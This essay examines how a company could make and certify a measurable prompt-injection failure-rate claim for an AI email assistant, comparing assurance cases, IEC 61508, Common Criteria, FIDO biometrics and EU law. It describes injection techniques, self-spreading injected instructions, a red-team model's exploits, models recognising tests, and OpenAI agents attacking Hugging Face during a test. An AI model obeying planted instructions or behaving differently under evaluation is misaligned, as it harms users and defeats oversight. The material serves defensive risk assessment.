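The approved address list lets the company say, without exception, where the email assistant's mail can go. For harms the list doesn't prevent, such as a misleading summary, the company has only a rate. If its salespeople call the assistant "99.9% secure", a customer can't test that claim or work out how many breaches to expect.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured if there are good reasons to believe that it will never, or only very rarely, show certain harmful behaviours. They want a number for "rarely", "say, no more than once in a million demands", where a demand is an occasion when the system has to work. They welcome recent work that makes AI more reliable, but they don't count it as assurance until someone can justify a claim that failures will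 stay below some bound.

*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes Google's aim as high confidence that its controls accurately enforce its security policies. Only the confidence is a matter of degree in that definition. "99.9% secure", however, could refer to a rate or to the confidence in a rate.

### From a slogan to a claim

The customer might first ask what the 99.9% is a percentage of. Suppose 1 in 1,000 incoming emails is hostile, and the assistant obeys 1 in 1,000 of those. Then 1 in a million incoming emails causes a breach, and a salesperson could truthfully advertise either figure. If attackers start sending ten times as many hostile emails, the second figure rises to about 1 in 100,000, although the assistant hasn't changed. The claim should therefore give the rate per hostile email, with a separate estimate of how many hostile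 emails arrive.

People can also mistake the failure rate on a hard test for the rate in ordinary use. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), OpenAI chose difficult situations when it tested whether Sol and Luna mislead their users, so the results don't represent failure rates in ordinary use.

The claim must also identify the system's exact version and settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update that gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, still had the July version. Two models therefore had the same name, and paying ChatGPT users could also choose how much effort the model put into each answer. A rate measured on one version at one setting might not apply to other versions or settings.

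The claim must also define a breach, because a tester who counts only forwarded mail will report a lower rate for the assistant than one who also counts misleading summaries. Bloomfield and Rushby describe risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so if the severity is fixed, limiting the frequency limits the risk. But attackers can choose the most damaging breach available, so the claim needs either a limit on the harm from each breach or a separate rate for each level of harm. Willison was impressed that 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant, but he wouldn't recommend using such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

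One breach can also lead to others. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's testers found hidden instructions that made agents copy them into email replies, files and Slack posts. This happened in simulated environments. Suppose each breach sends copies to *m* other assistants, and each of those obeys with probability *p*. The first breach then causes *mp* more on average, those cause (*mp*)² more, and so on. If *mp* is below 1, the expected total is

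1 + *mp* + (*mp*)² + … = 1/(1 − *mp*).

With *p* = 1/1,000 and 500 copies per breach, each original breach becomes two on average. With 1,000 copies or more, the sum grows without bound, and the attack can keep spreading until it runs out of assistants. A limit of ten copies would keep the increase to about 1%.

### Which attackers the rate covers

If a claim doesn't state an attacker class and an attempt budget, its rate describes only the emails in the test. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the chat instead of in outside content. One technique, Fake Chain-of-Thought, worked more than 95% of the time against an older model and works less than 10% of the time against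 GPT-5.6 Sol. That could still be far above the average, so an attacker who knows which technique to use may do much better than 0.05%.

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training its models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was trained against the same attacker that later tested it. This is a good way to strengthen a model, but the resulting rate may not hold for an attacker that uses different methods.

The budget should include the attacker's practice as well as the attempts the defender sees. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack a vending machine that an AI agent ran in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting an item's price to 50 cents.

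A bound for each email must also hold after the attacker has learned from earlier emails. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the mathematics for this, but applies it to a fallible checker rather than an attacker. If the chance of an error is at most α at every step, whatever happened before, then the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is at most *n*α. A good average on a fixed test doesn't establish this condition, and where nobody can defend the condition, the paper treats the bound as a target rather than a measured guarantee.

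### The full claim for the email assistant

Putting these parts together, the company might write:

> Release 12 of the assistant, with the model, settings and address list named in its test report, has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of obeying each hostile email, whatever the sender has learned from earlier ones. "Obeying" means following a hidden instruction to send, change or delete anything, or to misinform the user. Each time the assistant obeys, it can send at most ten messages, all to approved addresses. The claim covers outsiders who send up to 100 emails and spend up to $50,000 on preparation, including practice on a copy of the assistant. We are 95% confident in the claim. It lapses after six months, or earlier if anyone changes the assistant, publishes an effective new kind of attack, or finds that the assistant obeyed 20 or more of 10,000 hostile emails.

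By the rule for repeated steps, an attacker who uses all 100 emails has at most a 10% chance of causing a breach.

The last sentence of the claim is there because evidence goes out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that many companies build on another firm's language model, which that firm can update without notice. A newer model may also be less secure. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the admission in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) that jailbreak resistance had regressed. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the two new models refuse to do.

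The limit of 20 breaches means that results from actual use can override the original test results. If the true chance of a breach is at most 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 hostile emails should cause at most ten breaches on average, and the chance of 20 or more is at most about 0.3%. The limit works only if the company looks for breaches.

A customer can now estimate the breaches in a year by multiplying the bound by the number of hostile emails:

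| Hostile emails in a year | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003 breaches | 0.000003 breaches |
| 2 million | 2,000 breaches | 2 breaches |

These are upper limits on the average number of breaches, assuming the claim is true and covers all the attackers. If the emails succeed or fail independently, even an average of two breaches a year means about an 86% chance of at least one in a given year. A large company that wanted at most a 5% chance of any breach among its 2 million hostile emails would need a bound of about 1 in 39 million.

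### The argument behind the number

The company then has to justify the claim in an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when the claim is about safety. The assurance case needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

For the email assistant, the evidence might be a test in which it ignored all 2,995 hostile emails, enough for an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. The argument also depends on several smaller claims: that the test emails are at least as dangerous as those the attackers the claim covers will send, that the program judging the results recognised every breach, and that the tested assistant is the one customers use.

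Lee and colleagues sort claims about AI into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based ones, and expect some claims to fit more than one type. For a rate, it also matters what the company compares it with. "The assistant never obeys a hidden instruction" is an absolute claim, while "It obeys no more often than our human secretaries" is a comparative one. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often make comparative claims because nobody formally certified the people or systems the AI would replace. A correct comparison may still offer little protection, since the secretaries may be easy to fool. "It obeys at most 1 in 1,000 hostile emails" is a threshold claim. The company can test it without knowing how often the secretaries are fooled, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

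### Why confidence cannot be dropped

Suppose the company wants to claim a failure rate of at most one in a million. It thinks there is a 2% chance that the test emails were too weak, a 2% chance that the judge missed a kind of breach, and a 1% chance that customers have a different version. These chances add up to 5%, so the company can be at least 95% sure that its argument is sound. If the argument is unsound, the company knows nothing about the failure rate.

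Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright worked out in 2007 how much the missing 5% can matter. Let *P* be the unknown probability that the system fails on a demand. We are sure to degree 1 − *x* that *P* is at most *y*, and we know nothing about *P* otherwise. In the worst case, *P* equals *y* if we are right and 1 if we are wrong, so the overall probability of failure on the next demand is at most

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

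With *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.000001, this is 5.0001%, or about 50,000 times the bound of one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the doubt, *x*. Improving the bound to one in a billion would leave the total at about 5%, while raising the confidence to 99.9% would reduce it to about 0.1%.

For the company that receives 2 million hostile emails a year, a rate of one in a million appeared to mean two breaches a year. The expected number could be as high as 100,000, because there is a 5% chance that the assistant obeys every hostile email. Reporting only the one-in-a-million rate leaves out nearly all of the possible risk.

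An assistant that ignored thousands of emails in a test can still have a failure rate near 100% in use, because an attacker may find an email that works almost every time and then send nothing else. Adaptive attacks nearly always beat MetaSecAlign, for example, though it had done well in its original test. For a reactor's shutdown system, by contrast, a few successful shutdowns would rule out the possibility that it always fails.

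Further evidence can lower the 5% figure considerably. The company might have a separate reason to be certain that *P* can't exceed some value *z*, even if its main argument is wrong. The overall limit then becomes (1 − *x*)*y* + *xz*. Trials without a breach also help, because a system with a high failure rate would probably have failed one of them. After 1,000 such trials, the most worrying possibility is a rate of about 1 in 1,000, which would have had a 37% chance of going unnoticed. By Bayes' rule, this gives the limits in the last two rows:

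| What the company knows, besides being 95% sure of one in a million | Highest overall chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1 in 20 |
| The rate is certainly no worse than 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 new trials without a breach | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 new trials without a breach | about 1 in 345,000 |

The last two rows require the new trials to be independent and to resemble the attacks that will come. Repeating a test with the same emails wouldn't reduce the doubt about whether those emails were too weak. The model must also behave the same way in trials and in use, which is becoming harder to assume. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

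The calculation is also valid only if the 95% is a degree of belief about the rate, and a 95% upper confidence limit from a test is not a degree of belief.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that testing can ever provide very high confidence in a language model. Engineers normally combine testing with a thorough understanding of how a system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would rather trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can assure by ordinary means. The approved address list is one of these parts.

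### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's July 2026 browser test of Claude Opus 5 includes many parts of a complete claim, including the model, its safeguards, the attackers and the number of attempts. No attacks succeeded with the safeguards on, but that result is not itself an upper bound on the attack success rate.

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for two models that it was bringing to ChatGPT. Bao Yilong, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives these scores from the card:

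| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the instructions with the highest authority | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| Resisting indirect prompt injection | 97.13% | 95.80% |

Cross reports the same scores and treats the gap of 2.86 percentage points between Sol's two results as the main concern. If the scores are shares of attacks that failed, the ratio is more striking, because attacks succeeded 287 times as often in the second test (2.87%) as in the first (0.01%). OpenAI's previous models showed a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates under attacks through chat and higher ones under attacks on agents through outside content. The second kind of attack is the main risk for an email assistant.

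At a rate of 2.87%, 2 million attacks would cause 57,400 breaches. This isn't a reliable forecast for a customer, because OpenAI tested the models with GPT-Red, and the people who write real hostile emails may be less skilled or may know techniques that GPT-Red lacks. Bao's article also gives no confidence level for the score and no attempt budget, so the customer can't tell whether 2.87% is the risk from one try or from many. For the jailbreak tests, Bao does report that OpenAI tried several attack budgets, and that both new models resisted more often than GPT-5.6 Sol at every one.

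Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI expects some attacks on AI browsers to persist. A company that builds on OpenAI's models therefore has to state a rate for any attacks that its other controls don't prevent.

### Who chooses the threshold

Even with a complete claim, someone still has to make a yes-or-no decision, but about whether a rate such as 1 in 1,000 is low enough rather than whether the system is secure. The answer depends partly on who bears the losses from breaches.

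Suppose the assistant saves the large company $400,000 a year, and each breach costs the company $200. With 2 million hostile emails, the company breaks even at a rate of

400,000 / (2,000,000 × 200) = 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose each breach also costs the company's customers $1,800, because the leaked mail contains their details. Counting everyone's losses, the break-even rate is

400,000 / (2,000,000 × 2,000) = 1 in 10,000.

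If the actual rate is 1 in 2,000, there are 1,000 breaches a year. The company is $200,000 better off, and its customers lose $1.8 million. Even if its managers had measured the rate perfectly and reported it honestly, they would still have a reason to switch the assistant on.

The developers of the underlying models face a similar choice. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and decides at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These people probably know the systems best, but outsiders may bear the loss if those protections fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

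One remedy is to make whoever sets the threshold liable for the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that the Code of Hammurabi, nearly 4,000 years ago, condemned a builder to death if a badly built house fell and killed its owner. A milder rule that made the company repay its customers' $1,800 would move the company's own break-even point to 1 in 10,000. But this works only if someone notices the breach and traces it to the assistant, the company can afford to pay, and money can make up for the harm. If any of these conditions fails, the customers should have to agree to the rate, or someone who answers to them should set it.

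## How standards treat rates now and how they could accept them

Standards are one way to take the choice of threshold out of the seller's hands. A standards body publishes the requirements, a laboratory tests the product, and customers can rely on the certificate without repeating the work. What they can conclude from it depends on the kind of claim behind it:

| Scheme | Applies to | Kind of claim |
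|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Security products | No attack works below a stated level of difficulty |
| IEC 61508 | Equipment that prevents accidents | Dangerous failures stay below a stated rate |
| FIDO biometric certification | Fingerprint and face readers | Wrong acceptances stay below a stated rate in a prescribed test |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Products with software sold in the EU | The product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities |

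### Adding up the difficulty of an attack

Evaluators who use the Common Criteria estimate the "attack potential" that an attacker would need to break a product. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists the five factors they consider: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to attack it, and equipment. Each factor earns points, and the evaluators add them up. The general method uses these ranges, most of which appear in slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips:

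| Factor | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several experts) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-made tools) |

Suppose an expert (6 points) can break a chip after two months of work (7), with restricted documents (3), moderately difficult access (4) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 24. A product earns the highest grade only if every workable attack the evaluators find scores at least 25, so this chip misses it by one point. If any of those attacks scores below 10, the product doesn't earn even the lowest grade.

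A grade is therefore a yes-or-no claim that nobody with less than a certain attack potential can break the product. It contains no probability, so when an attack works only sometimes, evaluators have to convert its success rate into effort. An email that the invented assistant obeys 1 time in 1,000 takes about 1,000 tries to succeed. If someone proficient (3 points) needs a month (4 points) to prepare it, using public information and an ordinary computer, the attack scores 7 and the assistant gets no grade.

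An assistant that obeyed 1 in a million malicious emails would score little better, because a spammer can send a million emails in under a week, which adds at most one point. The scale was designed for attacks in which each try uses up some of the attacker's time or resources, so failure rates that differ by a factor of a thousand get nearly the same score.

For smartcards, evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of using it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) explains that the two can differ greatly, for example once somebody has published a script online, but the final score is the sum of both. Against an email assistant, nearly all the work goes into finding the attack, so a fairly high total could describe an attack that took months to find but that anyone can now use with no effort.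 A later version, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, adds a factor for samples whose secrets the attacker already knows. Such samples resemble an attacker's own copy of the assistant.

The Common Criteria once had a separate rating for mechanisms, such as passwords, that an attacker may defeat by guessing even if they contain no mistake. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (1999) called this rating strength of function. Evaluators could calculate the odds of a correct guess from the number of possible passwords, but they have no such calculation for a language model.

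### Failure targets, and why software gets methods instead

IEC 61508 is an international standard for systems that prevent accidents, such as one that shuts off the gas when a boiler overheats. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) with a numerical target:

| SIL | Probability of failing when needed, for functions needed rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed often or all the time |
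|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the level based on the risk the function has to control. Part 5 of the standard, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), gives examples of how to do this.

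Engineers can check these targets by calculation when failures come from parts wearing out. They have records of how often each type of relay fails and can combine the rates of all the parts in a circuit. *IEC 62061*, a summary of the related machinery standard by the safety equipment maker Pilz, applies the hourly limits to "dangerous random hardware failures".

Software doesn't wear out. A bug is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the wrong input arrives, so a second copy given the same input would fail too. Engineers call such failures systematic. Nobody can look up a failure rate for a new program, and at the higher safety levels, measuring one by testing could take impractically long, as Butler and Finelli showed. IEC 61508 therefore mostly prescribes methods for writing and checking software, which become stricter as the level rises.

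A claim that a program meets SIL 3 therefore usually means that its developers used the methods for SIL 3, not that someone measured its failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues' doubt about the Orange Book applies here too. Good methods probably help, but nobody knows by how much.

The hourly targets would also work poorly for attacks. An assistant that obeys 1 in 1,000 hostile emails has about 3 × 10⁻⁷ breaches per hour at the firm that gets three such emails a year, which is within the range for SIL 2. At the company that gets 2 million, the same assistant has a breach every four or five hours, a rate more than 20,000 times too high even for SIL 1. Attackers could therefore make a product lose its SIL by sending more emails.

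### A certified rate for fingerprints and faces

Biometric readers come closest to what the email assistant needs, because laboratories already certify their error rates, including some measured under attack. A fingerprint reader compares two images that are never identical, so it will sometimes accept a stranger. NIST's guidelines for logging in to government systems limit how often this may happen. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, the latest revision tightened the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

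The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, runs a certification programme with a similar limit. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) gives these criteria for readers built into devices:

| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test subjects for the first two rates | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| Strangers accepted | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
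| Owners rejected | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Fakes accepted | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

The limits on how often the reader accepts strangers or rejects owners apply to "the upper bound of an 80% confidence interval", not to the measured rate. The laboratory gets many comparisons from few people by checking each person's recorded attempts against everyone else's stored fingerprint or face. With 245 subjects there are 29,890 pairs. If the reader falsely matches none of them and the pairs count as independent trials, the 80% upper limit is about 1 in 19,000, well below 1 in 10,000.

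A test with 25 subjects gives only 300 pairs, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 190. One paragraph in the requirements contradicts the table by assigning the limit of 1 in 10,000 to levels 2 and 2+. The table is probably right, because 25 subjects could hardly support such a low rate.

The pairs aren't independent, since one person with unusual fingers may cause several errors, and up to four fingers of the same person can count as different subjects. Laboratories allow for this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from their own results to see how much the error rate varies.

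FIDO also requires a reader to keep the same setting throughout the test. A stricter setting rejects more fakes but also more owners, so a manufacturer could otherwise pass each part with a different setting. FIDO limits how many fingers an owner may register, since each one gives a stranger another chance to be accepted. The combined rate, calculated with the formula for repeated tries, must not exceed 1 in 10,000, so a reader with a rate of 1 in 50,000 for one finger can have five registered.

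### What happens when the stranger brings a fake

FIDO warns that the 1 in 10,000 rate describes someone who "will spend no effort in order to be recognized as a different individual" and gives no information about a dedicated attacker. For fakes, FIDO uses a measure from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, the "proportion of impostor attack presentations using the same PAI species that result in accept". A "PAI species" is a kind of fake, such as all the rubber fingers made by one method.

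Laboratories test six easier kinds of fake and eight harder ones, and the biometric reader must stay within the limit for each kind. A good average therefore can't hide a weakness to one kind of mask, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 0.05% can hide a weakness to Fake Chain-of-Thought.

FIDO's limits for fakes are still much looser than its limits for strangers. If each try is independent and a device allows five before asking for a PIN, the highest permitted rates give:

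| What the thief presents | One try | Five tries |
|---|---|---|
| The thief's own finger, at 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| A fake, at 7% | 7% | 30% |
| A fake, at 15% | 15% | 56% |

Some people find these rates unacceptable. FaceTec, which sells face recognition software, quoted a draft NIST guideline that recommended accepting fewer than 15% of fakes, and urged NIST to require a rate of 0.0. But no finite test can establish a rate of zero. A public comment published by NIST (2020) called an earlier recommendation of 10% "far too high" and considered 0.1%, measured over at least 1,000 tests, reasonable. A thousand tests are too few to establish that rate, because even if the system rejected every fake, the 95% upper confidence limit on the acceptance rate would be 0.3%.

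According to the same comment, a limit on accepted fakes is meaningless without a limit on rejected owners, since a reader that rejects everyone accepts no fakes. The 2023 version of ISO/IEC 30107-3 introduced a measure that combines the two errors, as Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* describes. A standard for email assistants would need something similar, because otherwise an assistant that ignored all mail would be rated the safest.

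### What biometrics has that language models lack

The comment to NIST also distinguished "static" threats, which a fixed set of tests can cover, from constantly changing attacks that use stolen, altered or synthetic digital data. The FIDO Alliance makes a similar distinction in its programme for checking identity over the internet. An attacker may bypass the camera and feed a fake video straight into the software. FIDO sets no maximum rate for these injection attacks, which are unrelated to prompt injection despite the name. The manufacturer has to document its protections, and the laboratory checks the documentation.

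Biometrics has certified rates for attackers who do nothing or present one of a limited number of physical fakes, but not for attackers who can work in software, as an email assistant's attackers always do.

A laboratory can estimate how often a fingerprint reader will accept a stranger's finger, because it can recruit a sample of people, and next year's strangers will have much the same kinds of fingers as this year's. Hostile emails have no comparable population to sample, because attackers write new ones in response to the assistant. Fake fingerprints also improve, but each one takes materials and labour, and a thief usually needs to hold the victim's phone to use it, whereas a hostile email can reach a million assistants at once.

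A device can also count failed attempts and then require a PIN. FIDO requires its certified devices to limit attempts, and its programme for face checks over the internet allows at most five. A mail server can't so easily identify which of the day's emails were attempted attacks. Finally, a laboratory testing a fingerprint reader knows whose finger is on it, so it can recognise every wrong acceptance, whereas people may disagree about whether a summary is misleading.

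### Does a known 0.2% rate break the Cyber Resilience Act?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires that a product "be made available on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Suppose a company's own tests show that 0.2% of hostile emails succeed against its assistant, about the rate Anthropic reported for a single attempt against Opus 5. Can the company sell the assistant in the EU after 11 December 2027, when most of the Act's obligations take effect?

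The Act probably does not cover an assistant that people use through a website. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's final guidance of July 2026, software that a company runs remotely for its users is usually outside the Act. If the company builds the assistant into a mail program that people install, the Act can also cover remote processing that the program needs, provided the company developed that processing or is responsible for it.

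If the Act does apply, the flaw seems to count as known. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that a manufacturer may learn of a vulnerability through its own internal testing. This creates an awkward incentive not to measure failure rates, because a company that does so knows more than one that doesn't. The incentive is limited because, as Orrick reports, manufacturers must test effectively and regularly, and must check whether new threats require new tests.

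The flaw also seems exploitable. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one with the "potential to be effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions". Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch* emphasises that a purely theoretical weakness doesn't qualify. But at a 0.2% success rate per email, 500 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 500 emails is practical for almost anyone.

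Read literally, the requirement would keep the assistant off the market, along with every other product whose language model processes text from strangers and sometimes follows instructions in it. The Commission's draft points to a milder reading. It calls the requirement "a risk-based obligation" and lets the manufacturer decide whether a product is secure enough to release, based on how severe a vulnerability is, how easily attackers can exploit it and what harm could follow. Freshfields, another law firm, likewise concludes from the final guidance that manufacturers need not fix every known vulnerability as soon as they discover it.

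A risk-based reading of the regulation doesn't let manufacturers choose any failure rate they like. According to Orrick, they have to judge risk against the level of security the regulation requires, not against their own costs or appetite for risk. If the available measures can't reduce a risk far enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose.

The Commission's explanation of "known exploitable vulnerabilities" contains no rate below which a vulnerability stops counting. An attack success rate of 0.2% is therefore most plausibly neither a violation in itself nor a defence. The company can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable if the mail server delivers only to approved addresses and the assistant can't delete anything. That argument is very weak if 1 hostile email in 500 can cause any document in the mailbox to be sent out, because a known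 and practical design change would prevent most of the harm.

This answer is uncertain because the guidance isn't binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) predicts that the guidance will influence how national authorities enforce the Act.

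### The AI Act and standards for AI security

The EU's AI Act comes closer to encouraging providers to report a failure rate. Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, so the requirement would cover the recruiter's model in David C's example, which a candidate tricks with a hidden line in a CV. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. That statement could include an attack success rate, but the Act sets no maximum rate and leaves the technical detail to European standards.

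Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the Act's security requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Whether a known injection rate is compatible with one law may therefore decide whether it is compatible with the other. According to Orrick, the Commission has left the overlap for possible later guidance.

Standards for AI security have mostly followed IEC 61508's approach to software, which is to prescribe practices rather than a failure rate. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, lists good practices for securing AI systems, such as assessing threats and testing before release, but sets no permitted rate of successful attacks. In 2025 NIST began to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including agents. Such lists give an auditor something definite to check, but a company could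 follow all of them and still have an assistant that obeys 1 hostile email in 10.

### A maximum rate and a prescribed test

Regulators could instead follow FIDO by setting a maximum attack success rate and prescribing the test. Customers could then compare products, and small companies would know in advance what they must achieve. Costs would also be predictable, as they are under iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European method that lets evaluators plan their work within a fixed time.

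Developers would tune their products to the test. If the test's attacks were public, a company could train its model to ignore those particular emails, and the results would soon be as misleading as MetaSecAlign's good score in its original test.

Companies could also resubmit an assistant until it passed by luck. Suppose the maximum failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the laboratory wants the same 80% confidence as FIDO. The assistant must then withstand 1,609 independent attempts to breach it. An assistant with twice the permitted failure rate has a 4% chance of passing a single test, but an 18% chance of passing at least once if its maker can submit it five times, with fresh attacks each time. For an assistant exactly at the limit, those chances are 20% and 67%.

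Laboratories can prevent much of this by keeping their attacks secret, writing new ones for each test and publishing failed results. FIDO already gives the laboratory sole access to some products during testing and forbids it to share the test images with the manufacturer. Copying FIDO's rule for fakes would also help. A product would have to pass for each known technique, so easy successes against many techniques couldn't offset a serious weakness to one.

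The test must also change as attacks do. A 2018 draft of FIDO's requirements let a reader accept almost half the fakes of one kind if it accepted fewer than 20% of most others. By 2020 the limit was 7%. In 2021 FIDO added a lower level with a 15% limit, and in 2023 it added deepfake videos to the test. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* describes another certifier that recently added criteria for injection attacks. Revisions every year or two may be enough for masks and rubber fingers, but attackers can rewrite an email in minutes, so a test of language models would go out of date much faster.

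### A maximum rate for each level of attacker

A certifier could also add a probability to the Common Criteria's grades. A certificate might state that no attacker with fewer than 14 points of attack potential has more than a 1% chance of causing a breach. This is a worst-case rate for attackers with a budget, and it covers methods that nobody has listed, so the laboratory's experts would have to invent attacks as well as repeat old ones. Certifiers could build on existing practice, since ISO/IEC (2022) describes attack-based evaluation as one of two main approaches in the current Common Criteria, alongside evaluation against a specification.

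Companies would most likely abuse this scoring by exaggerating how difficult an attack is. For example, if an attack is easy for anyone who knows an assistant's hidden instructions, the assistant's maker could call those instructions sensitive, which adds 7 points to the difficulty score, even if a stranger can get them by asking the assistant. A company might also look for a laboratory that tends to give high difficulty scores. Publishing the points for each factor would let outsiders challenge them, and scoring the use of an attack separately would show which attacks are hard to devise but easy to reuse.

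An attack's point total may fall even if the product stays the same. Suppose an attack once required an expert (6 points), a month (4) and sensitive documents (7), for a total of 17. If a language model now lets a layman with the same documents do it in under a week, the total falls to 8, which is too low for any grade.

The evidence is an even bigger problem. A laboratory can report that its experts found no attack below 14 points, but the designers of many defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke could have reported the same. Such a report is informative for a smartcard because similar cards have been attacked for decades. For language models, an honest laboratory would probably have to refuse most products a grade, at least for harms that no deterministic control prevents. The refusal would be useful to customers, but few companies would pay for it.

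### Disclosure with monitoring and an expiry date

The least ambitious option is to set no common maximum failure rate. A company would publish its rate with the other parts of a complete claim and monitor the product in use, and its certificate would expire on a set date unless it tested the product again. Customers with little to lose could accept a rate that a bank would refuse, and nobody would have to claim that a test covers every attacker.

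Parts of this system already exist in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and it will generally require them to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. According to Orrick, a software update that significantly changes a product's security risks can also require a new assessment. Switching to a new language model would often be such a change, though a company could call it a minor update to avoid the assessment.

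Companies could abuse monitoring by not looking hard for breaches. In the claim for the email assistant, the certificate lapsed if the company found 20 or more breaches in 10,000 hostile emails. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100, ten times the certified maximum, but the company notices only a tenth of its breaches. It will then find about 10 and have a more than 99% chance of keeping its certificate. To discourage this, a certifier could send harmless test attacks to the live product without warning and check how many of the successful ones the company reported.

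The expiry date also protects poorly against sudden changes. Suppose a certificate lasts six months, and after one month somebody publishes an attack that works 96% of the time. If a customer gets 250 hostile emails a month and every attacker adopts the new method, the customer can expect about 1,200 breaches in the remaining five months, compared with about one at the certified rate of 1 in 1,000. A certifier therefore needs the power to suspend a certificate within days of a new attack, and customers need to be told of the suspension.

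Even so, disclosure seems the best place to start for language models, because it depends on the weakest assumption about future attackers. A prescribed test could also serve as a minimum requirement, to exclude products that fail against well-known attacks. Neither would justify certifying an assistant that can send any document to anyone, when its maker could claim much more by restricting it to an approved address list.
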